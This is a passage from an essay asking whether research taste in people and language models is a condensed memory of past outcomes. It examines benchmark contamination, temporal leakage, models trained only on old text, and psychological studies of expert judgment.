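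Hinton, LeCun and Bengio therefore went against prevailing opinion much more clearly than they went against the results. They also had results that their critics lacked, since they were among the few people who could train the networks. Even LeCun's case in 2007 rested on outcomes. He showed neural networks beating support-vector machines, and argued that attachment to a theory worked out for simpler models was holding the field back. The appeals to theory and elegance came largely from the critics, who lost the dispute. An interviewee of Cardon and colleagues remembered newcomers from mathematics dismissing the networks because their own theorems were more elegant.

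### Those who persisted and lost

The people we remember from history are also a selective sample. To learn whether holding out against the prevailing opinion is a sign of good judgment, we need to know about everyone who did so, including those who were wrong, and about people who went along with it. The cases so far give a little of this information.

| | Paid off | Did not pay off |
|---|---|---|
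| With prevailing opinion | Support-vector machines on small datasets | A further decade of work on convex methods |
| Against prevailing opinion | The Wright brothers; neural networks | Lilienthal and Langley; hand-built knowledge after neighbouring fields had dropped it |

The same interviewee estimated that optimisation researchers spent about ten years and wrote thousands of papers looking for better convex methods, and that none of their machines worked once the large datasets arrived. He also described people in speech, writing and text analysis who tried to build human knowledge into their programs. Data "swept away" their work in field after field, and he compared them to people who believe in a regime all their lives and then watch it collapse. Continuing with hand-built knowledge eventually became as contrarian as working on neural networks had been, but nobody gives prizes for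 it.

The lower right-hand cell must be far larger than the table shows, because failed contrarians seldom give interviews. Suppose 1,000 researchers each defy their field with no special judgment, and each has a 2% chance of being right. About 20 will succeed, and all of them can truthfully describe years of ridicule and a belief that carried them through. The 980 or so who fail could tell the same story, except for the success.

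The same selection happens in one person's memory. Beveridge cites a survey by Platt and Baker in which 7% of the scientists who replied said their intuitions were always correct, while the rest gave estimates ranging from 10% to 90%. He thought these figures were probably too high, since people remember their successes better, and several eminent scientists had said that most of their intuitions prove wrong and are then forgotten. Szegedy's recollection that everybody called his best work useless deserves the same caution.

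The record of past outcomes can also justify backing an unlikely idea. If an ordinary project has a 50% chance of producing something worth 1, and a long shot has a 2% chance of producing something worth 100, the long shot is worth four times as much on average. Researchers who knew their field's success rates perfectly would still want a few people to work on long shots, and those whose long shots succeeded would look like visionaries.

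Repeated success would be better evidence. If the twenty winners each made another bet of the same kind, we would expect 0.4 second wins by luck, so four or five would be impressive. Sutskever's career looks a little like this, since Patel credits him with work from AlexNet to GPT-3, the 2020 language model. But both were bets on neural networks, and success with the first made it much easier to find money and colleagues for the next. A clean test would need researchers to write down their unpopular bets when they make them, and someone to keep track of the ones that fail.

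### What is left of the view

These replies refute the idea that great researchers succeed by disregarding evidence. The stronger remaining claim is that some people use a kind of evidence that a tally of successes omits. The dispute over support-vector machines contains a good example.

In its simplest form, the popular kind of support-vector machine compares every training example with every other. That means 3.6 billion comparisons for 60,000 digits and about 196 trillion, or 54,000 times as many, for 14 million images, the eventual size of the ImageNet collection. A neural network goes through its examples one after another, so each pass over the larger set takes only about 233 times as much computation. Before anybody had run the contest, someone who understood this difference could expect a larger dataset to break the two methods' tie on digits, whereas the digit scores alone suggested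 that the tie would continue. Bengio and LeCun argued in 2007, five years before AlexNet, that support-vector machines would not cope with large and varied data.

This is one prediction, made by people with a stake in it, and nobody has collected the confident causal arguments from the same period that came to nothing. Still, understanding a method gave these people an advantage that a count of past successes would not have. Anyone could read how the two methods worked, and in principle so could a language model with a 2007 knowledge cutoff. The theory-based view therefore gives a reason to doubt that taste is only a record of past outcomes, but no reason to think that only people can have the rest of it.

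## The view that a model's hindsight is not taste

A language model that picks the winner among old ideas may not have taste, whatever taste consists of. Most tests of research judgment are *backtests*, the forecasting term for tests on past events. Jaffe and Sherburn note that these tests either ask a model to rank finished papers or check whether the ideas it proposes match papers that later became influential. Evaluators object that a model can answer correctly either by remembering how an idea turned out or by judging the idea, and the score doesn't show which it did.

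### Two ways to score 65%

Suppose a test consists of pairs of research ideas that have all been tried, and a model must name the idea in each pair that worked better. One model, the judge, has never read about any of these ideas but has enough skill to pick the winner 65% of the time. Another model, the rememberer, has no skill. It recalls the published result for 30% of the pairs and guesses on the rest, where it is right half the time, so it also scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65.

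On ideas from after both models' knowledge cutoffs, the judge stays near 65% accuracy and the rememberer falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. Accuracy on these ideas matters to people who want advice, because they need it for experiments whose results aren't yet published.

Real models probably have some skill and some memory. If a model recalls a share *r* of the results and picks the winner at a rate *s* among the rest, its accuracy is

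*a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*.

A score of 65% on published pairs fits many combinations of the two:

| Results recalled (*r*) | Skill on the rest (*s*) | Score on published pairs | Score on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% | 61% |
| 20% | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| 30% | 50% | 65% | 50% |

A tester who also gives the model some new pairs gets an estimate of *s* and can then solve for *r*:

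*r* = (*a* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

If the model scores 72% on published pairs and 60% on new ones, *r* is 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

With 100 pairs, a score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 7. The 15-point gap between the judge and the rememberer is therefore about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The estimate of *r* is less precise. In the example with 72% and 60%, its standard error is about 14 points, so the share that the model remembers could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 58%. Reducing that standard error to 5 points would take about 800 pairs of each kind.

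The formula also assumes that the model would have judged the pairs it remembers as well as it judges the others. If models remember famous results, and famous results were also easier to foresee, then the remaining pairs are harder and the formula understates how much the model remembers.

### Whose outcome the model uses

Supporters of the outcome view can reasonably reply that if taste is a condensed record of which past ideas worked, a model that answers from its record is doing what an experienced researcher does. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, likewise expect a model to pick up research intuition from papers more efficiently than people do from experience. We don't accuse a chess master of cheating for having seen similar positions before. If these supporters are right, removing a model's knowledge of outcomes before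 testing it also removes its taste.

The reply holds for the outcomes of other ideas but not for the outcome of the idea being judged. A model shows taste when it predicts how an idea will do from how other ideas turned out, unless the prediction also uses that idea's own result, which makes it hindsight. In principle, a tester could remove the idea's own result from the model's record and check whether the model still makes the same prediction.

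The researcher who tried forty ways of improving a language model found that fifteen of her twenty changes to the training text worked, which gave her an estimate of 0.73 for changes of that kind. Without the result of one of those fifteen, she would have fourteen successes in nineteen attempts and an estimate of 15/21, or 0.71. Because she condensed the twenty results into two numbers, seeing that result raises her estimate for that change only from 0.71 to 0.73. Someone who kept a list of all twenty results would know that the change worked.

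The more condensed a record is, the less room it leaves for hindsight. Part of the disagreement between the outcome view and the evaluators is therefore about how condensed a model's record is. A large language model can hold both general patterns and many individual results, so its answer about any particular idea could come from either.

The line between an idea's own outcome and the outcomes of other ideas is also blurry. BERT is a different idea from the Transformer, but it is a Transformer, so its success shows that attention was a better choice than recurrence in 2017. A tester could allow only outcomes that people knew when they made the choice. This rule is clear, but it excludes evidence that seems fair to use. Since 2017, researchers have become more confident that designs which keep many processors busy tend to succeed, partly because of the Transformer and partly because of work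 that does not depend on it. A model that applies this lesson to the 2017 choice is using both taste and hindsight, and nobody knows how to measure how much of each.

A little indirect leakage can also improve a score a lot. Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie show this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a model without leakage gives 60% to an event that then happens, it scores 0.16. If scraps of later text move its forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. This drop is 75% of the improvement the model would get from remembering the result outright. Moving 30% of the way gives 51%.

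A choice between two ideas can be even more sensitive to leakage. A model that would give the eventual winner a 45% chance without leakage will pick the loser. If leakage moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards 100%, it becomes 50.5% and the model picks the winner. Zhang and Stadie also point out that leakage helps most where the outcome surprised people and later text covered it heavily. The choices that give researchers a reputation for taste are mostly of this kind.

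### Why scores fall after the cutoff

A date split rules out both direct recall and indirect leakage, but it leaves the fewest usable ideas for the most capable models, because they tend to have the latest cutoffs. A fair comparison of several models requires ideas that came out after all their cutoffs.

A date split also doesn't correct for bias in how testers choose their pairs. If they take each pair from a paper that proposes a method and compares it with an older one, the new method will usually win. If it wins in eight pairs out of ten, a model that always picks whichever idea sounds newer will score 80% without taste or memory. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem in forecasting. After a company shuts down, newspapers write less about it, so a tester who later draws questions from the news will rarely ask about that company's future, although a forecaster at the time could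 easily have faced such questions.

A fall in accuracy after the cutoff is harder to interpret than the example of the judge and the rememberer suggests. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose answers arrived at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read an answer. They split each model's questions at the middle date, and four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half. Auditors usually take this pattern as a sign of memory. Zhang and Stadie attribute it to the model's legitimately greater knowledge of the period near its cutoff, which becomes less useful for later questions.

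For research taste, the equivalent is depreciation, the gradual loss that Sourbut describes. Suppose the judge loses half of its 15-point advantage over guessing in a year. A year after its cutoff it will score 57.5%, and it will be hard to show with 100 pairs that it is better than the rememberer, who would do about that well by luck roughly one time in fifteen. A test can therefore miss a model's real taste in a fast-moving field.

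Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester who has only scores and dates can't separate skill, fresh knowledge and memory, however many questions the test contains. They offer two ways of bringing in outside information. One looks for a jump in error exactly at the cutoff. They reason that knowledge goes stale gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at a particular date. But the jump measures only memory of results from just before the cutoff. Papers that build on a result keep appearing for years, so for an idea as old as the Transformer, this method would miss most of the indirect leakage.

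Their other method compares the model with a similar one whose training data could not have included any of the answers. Suppose the model's score falls from 72% on older pairs to 60% on newer ones, while the comparison model's falls from 61% to 56%. Staleness then explains five of the twelve points, and memory explains the other seven. This works only if the comparison model's knowledge goes stale at the same rate. If the comparison model is too weak to benefit from fresh knowledge, its score might not fall at all, and the tester would attribute all twelve points to memory.

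Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one clear sign of memory at a cutoff. In five other models whose scores had fallen suspiciously, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested. Zehan Li and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The average Brier score was 0.11 on questions that settled before any of the models' cutoffs and 0.24 on questions that settled after all of them, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions were not much harder.

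Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran until about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to each of them, they did about equally well. DeepSeek had read several more months of news, and this fresher background knowledge may explain some of its advantage, but seems unlikely to explain all of it. The human scores rule out the simplest alternative explanation. The findings don't quite contradict Zhang and Stadie's. Most of Li and colleagues' older questions had settled well before the models' cutoffs, so newspapers had plenty of time to repeat the answers, whereas a model has read very little about events from the final weeks of its training text.

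### A small fall in a reviewer's accuracy

For research papers, one measurement found hardly any fall in accuracy. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a program that produces ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its Automated Reviewer has a language model write five reviews of a paper and then combine them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the real ones. They report balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything gets 50%.

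The Automated Reviewer scored 69% at predicting whether papers from 2017 to 2024 were accepted, but those outcomes could have been in the model's training data. It scored 66% on papers from 2025, after the model's cutoff. The drop came entirely from rejected papers. The program would have accepted 45% of the rejected papers from the earlier years and 52% of those from 2025, while it rejected 17% of the accepted papers in both periods. For comparison, human reviewers agreed with one another 66% of the time in an experiment at another conference.

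The formula for *r* gives (0.69 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 9% of decisions remembered. With margins of error of 4 and 3 points, the true difference could be anywhere from about −2 to 8 points, and the share remembered anywhere from zero to almost a quarter. Lu and colleagues' conclusion that contamination had "at most, a minimal effect" fits their data.

But their finding is weak evidence of how much hindsight helps with choosing ideas. The reviewer reads the finished paper, including its results, so remembering them would help it little. It also has to predict a committee's decision, which later papers repeat far less often than a result. Memory would help a model much more if it had to predict the result from a description of the idea.

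### Asking a model to forget

If testers could make a model set aside what it knows, they could use the whole history of research as a test. Li and colleagues tried the simplest method, telling their models to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between questions the models could have read about and questions they couldn't. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and international affairs, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder for models to set aside. If so, the instruction would work worst on famous research results, which testers would naturally pick when looking for old ideas with clear outcomes.

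Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem, although about 98% of the written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the date. Some models broke the rule outright. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed which parliaments had ratified the new members' accession, then answered with complete certainty that one would join.

In an earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Xin Gao and colleagues told three models to answer as if they knew nothing after a set date, then asked questions whose answers had changed since. When a question asked directly about the change, such as who the American president was, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When a question asked about something the change had affected, they switched about 19.2% of the time. For example, a model that knew nothing after 2018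 should say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, as scheduled. Models tended to say 2021 because they knew about the delay, even though the question didn't mention the pandemic. Indirect leakage in research works the same way.

Models trained to reason at length did much better on such questions, scoring 48% to 72%. But in Li and colleagues' study, reasoning models had a larger gap between pretended and real ignorance than the others, 0.097 against 0.067. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The difference in results is probably due to the tasks. The Olympics question has a correct answer for somebody in 2018, which a model can work out by thinking carefully. A forecast has no such answer, so the model would have to work out how unsure it would have been, which is hard when it knows what happened.

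Better prompts may help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) introduces prompts that make a model recall what it knows before it answers. These prompts beat direct answers and ordinary step-by-step reasoning on three sets of questions, with the largest gains where the later event had only caused the answer. But a test of taste requires the prompted model to match one that never read the outcome, which is harder than beating other prompts.

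People also struggle to set hindsight aside. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups that one of four endings had happened, varying the ending between groups, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who were told an ending considered it more likely than people who were told nothing, and gave more weight to the facts that pointed towards it. They were largely unaware of this, and when he asked people to answer as if they had not heard the ending, they still overestimated how much they would have known.

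So a tester can't get a fair human comparison by asking experts today which of two old ideas they would have backed. Many machine-learning researchers would now say, with good reasons, that they would have chosen attention in 2017, and some of them would be wrong. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using only forecasts that people recorded in the first two weeks after each question opened. Few researchers keep such dated records of their opinions about other people's ideas.

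### Models whose training text stops early

Instead of asking a model to ignore later results, developers could train it only on text written before them. The AI researcher Owain Evans argues for this in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. He suggests, for example, training a model on text up to 1989 and testing whether it can reinvent good ideas from the following decades, including the Transformer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more demanding test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he wants to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as proof of human-level general intelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, also suggest testing whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs by itself.

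Even with more careful training, Hassabis's version would have a weakness as a test of taste, because the examiner knows which breakthrough is coming. An examiner who tells the 1911 model to work on gravity has already made one of Einstein's most important choices for it. A test of judgment would have to include approaches that failed. In 1912 and 1913, the physicist Gunnar Nordström was developing a rival theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's. The examiner could describe both approaches to the 1911 model and ask which it would pursue. One such question would prove little, so the examiner would need many, including some about ideas that scientists of the time were right to dismiss.

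Developers have begun to build such models, but the models are still weak. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on roughly 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text. They believe it is the largest model of its kind. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists a few others, including TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900.

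Levine and colleagues asked such models to write computer programs in a modern language after showing them a few examples. Every correct answer was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is evidence of reasoning beyond the training text, but these tasks are much simpler than judging research.

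Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but some later text got in, and their model learned a few things about the Second World War and the United Nations. Old documents can carry the wrong date or a modern editor's introduction. Training the model to hold a conversation also brought in modern influence, because they used a current Claude model to grade its answers.

Even if every document were dated perfectly, the text would still contain some hindsight, because people keep and digitise what later turned out to matter. Evans calls this "a shadow of the future on past data". Papers from 1911 by a physicist who became famous are easier to find today than papers by a forgotten rival, so a model trained on the surviving record will see more work by people who later became famous.

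A poor result from one of these models would also be hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of their model on modern web text and found that the old-text version did worse on standard tests, even after they removed questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood. They attribute the gap to the subject matter of the old text and errors in scanning it. Models trained on raw scans reach only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raises this to 70%. If an old-text model scored 50% on pairs of research ideas and a modern model scored 65%, nobody could tell whether the difference came from memory or from the modern model being better. Zhang and Stadie make the same point about clean models in general. They argue that a model old enough to contain none of the answers is too out of date to resemble the model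 under test.

The yearly *SciTBERT* models, which run from 2013 to 2025, come closer. They can't give an opinion, but a tester could take a sentence that compares two ways of building a translation system, hide the name of the better one, and see what probabilities the 2016 version gives to "attention" and "recurrence". Repeating this with hundreds of old comparisons would give a crude measure of foresight, although it would be hard to tell a judgment from a preference for the more common word.

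In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite a landmark result as a puzzle without its field's technical terms and ask a modern model to solve it. This makes direct recall harder, but the puzzle still presents the problem in a form that somebody has already solved. A model that has read about the solution many times may recognise it without its usual name.

### Problems with no published answer

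Testers can avoid all of these difficulties by setting problems whose answers nobody has published, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with TasteVal's unreleased tasks. But they estimate that each task took 30 hours on average to design and build, which is one reason there are only eight. They also keep the details secret to stop the tasks from leaking into training text, so other researchers can't check them for flaws or judge how closely they resemble published problems.

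Testing a model on an unpublished problem also requires someone to find the answer. If the task takes a few days of computing, the tester can run what the model proposes and record the score. To test its judgment on whether a field should pursue some approach for the next ten years, the tester would have to wait ten years, and would never learn what the field could have achieved by doing something else.

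## Does human judgment behave like memory of outcomes?

The idea that taste is condensed experience was applied to people before it was applied to machines. If it is right, a researcher's judgment should improve as she sees more outcomes, be best where results come back quickly, and go wrong where past successes point away from the best choice. Psychologists, economists and researchers who study scientific careers have collected evidence on all three predictions, though little of it is about machine-learning researchers.

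### Do scientists improve with experience?

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published steadily for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication, and found that each physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. When they shuffled the citation counts at random among each physicist's own papers, the shuffled careers looked just like the real ones. Nobel Prizes have also gone to work from both ends of a career. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 physics prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won the 2002 chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

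They then modelled a paper's citations as

*c* = *Qp*,

where *p* is the potential of the project, drawn by luck from the same distribution for everybody, and *Q* is a factor that belongs to the scientist and multiplies the impact of all her papers. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, they estimated *Q* from the first half of the papers and again from the second half. In 95% of cases the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

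Luck matters more than *Q* in this model. Differences in *Q* account for an estimated 18% of the variance in the logarithm of citations. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) multiplies a project's citations by about 1.6 for *Q* and about 2.6 for *p*, if the other factor stays the same.

If judgment simply accumulated with experience, top papers would tend to come late in a career. For example, if *Q* doubled steadily over a career of 50 papers and luck varied as much as Sinatra and colleagues found, about 70% of top papers would fall in the second half of the sequence. A departure that large from an even split would be obvious in a sample of nearly 3,000 careers.

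But citations per paper don't measure how often a scientist's ideas succeed, so they can miss improvements in judgment. A physicist who learns to abandon bad ideas sooner may publish more papers a year, even if they are no better than her earlier ones. The yearly output of the most cited scientists in the sample rose almost threefold during their careers. Students and grants probably explain much of the rise, but better judgment could explain some of it.

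Careers in which papers don't get better over time also fit the outcome view if experience goes stale. If results lose half their value every year, taste stops growing at about the end of a doctorate. But if their half-life is ten years, a researcher has half of her eventual taste after ten years and three quarters after twenty, so her papers should still be improving in mid-career. Physics presumably moves slowly enough for that, so staleness doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement.

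The sample also leaves out people who quit science early, perhaps because their judgment never improved. *Q* is not the same as taste, either. In the model, everyone draws projects from the same pool and nobody chooses better than anyone else, but the data can't establish that. If a physicist always picked projects twice as promising, each of her papers would get twice the citations, and the formula would attribute the difference to her *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that *Q* may also reflect a scientist's university, her gender or the size of her field. About 20 papers are enough to estimate *Q* to within 10%, so physicists differ early and keep differing. If those differences reflect taste, physicists have most of it before they see most of the outcomes they could learn from.

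### Forecasting an experiment

A more direct test is to ask people what an experiment will show. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how people would perform on an effortful task under 15 arrangements of pay and psychological encouragement. Among the experts, accuracy did not improve with citations, academic rank or experience of the setting, and it did not differ by field.

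As a group, the experts predicted people's performance better than the non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 arrangements. If three arrangements really produce scores of 1,500, 1,900 and 2,000, a forecast of 2,500, 2,900 and 3,000 ranks them correctly even though every number is 1,000 too high. A researcher choosing experiments mostly needs the ranking, since someone with time for only one wants to know which is best. The experts' advantage was therefore in the skill that is less useful for choosing.

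DellaVigna and Pope's results count against the outcome view, with a few reservations. The non-experts also had a long record of relevant outcomes, because everyone has spent a lifetime being paid, thanked and nagged. Nobody has that kind of everyday experience of training neural networks, so amateurs would probably do much worse at ranking changes to one. The experts may also all have had enough experience that more would add little. Still, if more outcomes straightforwardly meant better judgment, professors should forecast better than assistant professors, and the study found no sign that they did.

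They also found that the average of the experts' forecasts came close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging reduces independent errors. If 100 forecasters each miss by about 10 points independently, their average misses by about 1, plus any bias they share. This finding fits the outcome view better, because it suggests that each expert has a partial, noisy record and that pooling the records helps a lot. A language model trained on the writing of thousands of researchers may get some of this benefit without having better judgment than any one of them.

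### Reviewers and authors

Peer reviewers often disagree about which research is good. In 2021 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference had a second set of reviewers assess some of the submissions, and the second set would have rejected about half the accepted papers. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, choosing at random the second time would reject three quarters of the papers accepted the first time, so reviewers do better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

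Authors know their own work far better than other people do. In January 2023, just after the deadline for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the organisers let a research team ask everyone who had submitted more than one paper to rank their submissions by quality. The answers would not affect any decision. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers. The papers that authors ranked highest received an average reviewer score of 4.80 out of 10, and those they ranked lowest received 4.50, a real but small difference.

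The survey also asked authors how likely it was that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as high as their highest-ranked one. The average answer was 36.6%, and this happened for 42.2% of them. They were a little overconfident, but they had a fair idea of how unpredictable reviewers are.

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed the same experiment's papers for 16 months after the conference. They could match 1,527 of them to citation records. The papers that authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as the ones they ranked last. For the 280 authors with several accepted papers, Su, Collina and colleagues also compared the authors' rankings with the reviewers' scores, and did the same for the 343 authors with several rejected papers:

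| Average citations | Accepted: higher | Accepted: lower | Rejected: higher | Rejected: lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By authors' ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| By reviewers' final score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

They conclude that authors predict impact better than reviewers do. For accepted papers, much of the authors' lead comes from a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Spread over 280 authors, it adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it is in. Without it, the gap between the higher and lower groups would be about 10 citations by the authors' ranking and about 11 by the reviewers' scores. With either method, the threshold for the top quarter is 21 citations in the higher group and 15 in the lower.

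Spotting the 979-citation paper is arguably the skill people mean by taste, but it is only one paper. The result for rejected papers is firmer. Among them, the authors' favourites did about twice as well as their least favourites, while the reviewers' scores hardly separated the papers.

If the lead among rejected papers is real, it fits poorly with the idea that judgment depends mainly on how many outcomes someone has seen. An experienced reviewer may have seen many more papers succeed and fail than a junior author. The author's advantage is detailed knowledge of this work, including whether the method succeeded for the reason the paper gives. Authors may also promote the papers they like more heavily. Su, Collina and colleagues found that early online posting and self-citation did not explain the result, but their checks don't cover talks or advice to students to build on the favourite.

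The experiments were finished and everyone could see the results, so neither authors nor reviewers were using the kind of foresight that matters for choosing experiments. The authors forecast how other researchers would receive the work, which is closer to the part of taste involved in interpreting results once they are in.

### When feedback is good enough

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are worse than they think, while Gary Klein had long admired the intuitions of fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree, but after several years of working together they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on when to trust an expert's hunch. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. They add that an expert's own confidence is an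 unreliable guide to whether these conditions hold.

Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but interviewers eventually drew out the cues they used, some of which were new to the medical literature. By contrast, political experts' long-range forecasts, collected over about 15 years, were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that this is because large political events depend on too many accidents for anyone to learn to predict them.

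A researcher who tests a few ideas a year meets the first condition only partly and the second hardly at all. Suppose ideas with some feature work 40% of the time and ideas without it work 20% of the time, which would be very useful to know. After 40 ideas of each type, the expected difference between the two success rates is about two standard errors, just enough to notice. Testing those 80 ideas takes 20 years at four a year. A researcher who runs three small experiments a week, on a question where a cue is equally informative, can run 80 in about six months. This agrees with Nanda's expectation that people learn to choose good experiments before they learn to set directions, although the arithmetic is no evidence that anyone learns at that rate.

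Kahneman and Klein call expertise fractionated when a professional has skill at some tasks in a field but not others. They describe financial and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and become overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. A researcher who is good at choosing experiments could easily make the same mistake and overrate her ability to choose a problem for her team to spend five years on.

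Feedback can also be fast and misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease to the patients he suspected. A supervisor can do something similar by giving the ideas she likes to her best student, with plenty of computing, and allowing only an afternoon for the ones she dislikes. Her record will then seem to confirm her taste, and a model trained on her laboratory's logs would learn her preferences as if they were facts about the ideas.

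When cues are weak, a formula that condenses an expert's past judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge, from the 11 scales of a personality test, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that weighted the scales to imitate that clinician's judgments. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case. A review published in 2000 covered 136 studies that compared formulas with experts, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

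Eleven weights held most of what those clinicians knew, and much of what the weights left out was noise. This is the best support in the psychological literature for treating judgment as compression, but it may not apply to research. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases and some assurance that changing conditions won't make it obsolete. Research teams often have the first two when choosing their next experiment, but may have none of the three when choosing their next research direction.

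### When memory gets in the way

If judgment is memory, it should fail when the past offers a tempting answer that isn't the best one. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested this by giving 34 strong chess players unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position with two winning lines. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that every young player learns. The other was less familiar and wins in three moves.

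All 6 grandmasters found the three-move win, compared with 3 of the 6 international masters, 2 of the 11 masters, and none of the 11 candidate masters, the weakest group. When Bilalić and colleagues moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter win found it. So the players knew the better solution, but focusing on the familiar one had kept them from seeing it.

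To measure how much the familiar solution hurt the experts' performance, the researchers gave 24 ordinary club players the position without the smothered mate. The best club players solved it about as often (63%) as international masters had solved the original (50%). The familiar solution had lowered the experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the stronger player normally wins every game. Another 12 strong players guessed that 74% of masters would find the shorter win.

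All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed to find it searched for about eight or nine seconds. A later summary, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), uses eye-movement recordings to explain that the first idea keeps drawing players' attention to the parts of the board that suit it, even while they believe they are looking for alternatives. The effect has a limit, though. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder.

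A familiar method that works well enough can therefore keep people from looking for a better one. A chess player who wins with a smothered mate gets no sign that she missed a better line. Recurrent networks were such a method in early 2017, when they produced the best translations available. A researcher whose method keeps yielding publishable gains has little reason to look for another, as she would if it failed outright.

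The grandmasters presumably had the most memories of the smothered mate, but those memories didn't mislead them. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that they had also stored the rarer pattern more firmly, so it came to mind within the few seconds that everybody spent checking. If so, a moderate record of outcomes misleads people and a very large one protects them, which would favor a model that has read almost everything. However, there were only six grandmasters, and people become grandmasters partly through talent, so the experiment can't separate the effects of experience and ability.

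The same rigidity is also hard to find in scientific careers. If experience made physicists rigid, their most cited papers should bunch near the start of the sequence of papers they publish, and they don't. Bilalić and colleagues quote the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that fundamental inventions come almost always from people who are "either very young or very new to the field". He could still be right, because he had much rarer achievements in mind than the best paper of an ordinary career.

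### What would settle it for machine learning

The best support for the outcome view comes from Goldberg's formulas and from the chess players, who make the mistakes we would expect if they relied on memory. The physicists' steady *Q*, and the failure of rank to predict accuracy in DellaVigna and Pope's study, count against the version in which taste simply grows with experience, but they are compatible with one in which people learn at very different rates or experience quickly becomes outdated. Authors' ability to pick out their own best rejected papers gives modest support to the view that judgment uses something besides a tally of past results.

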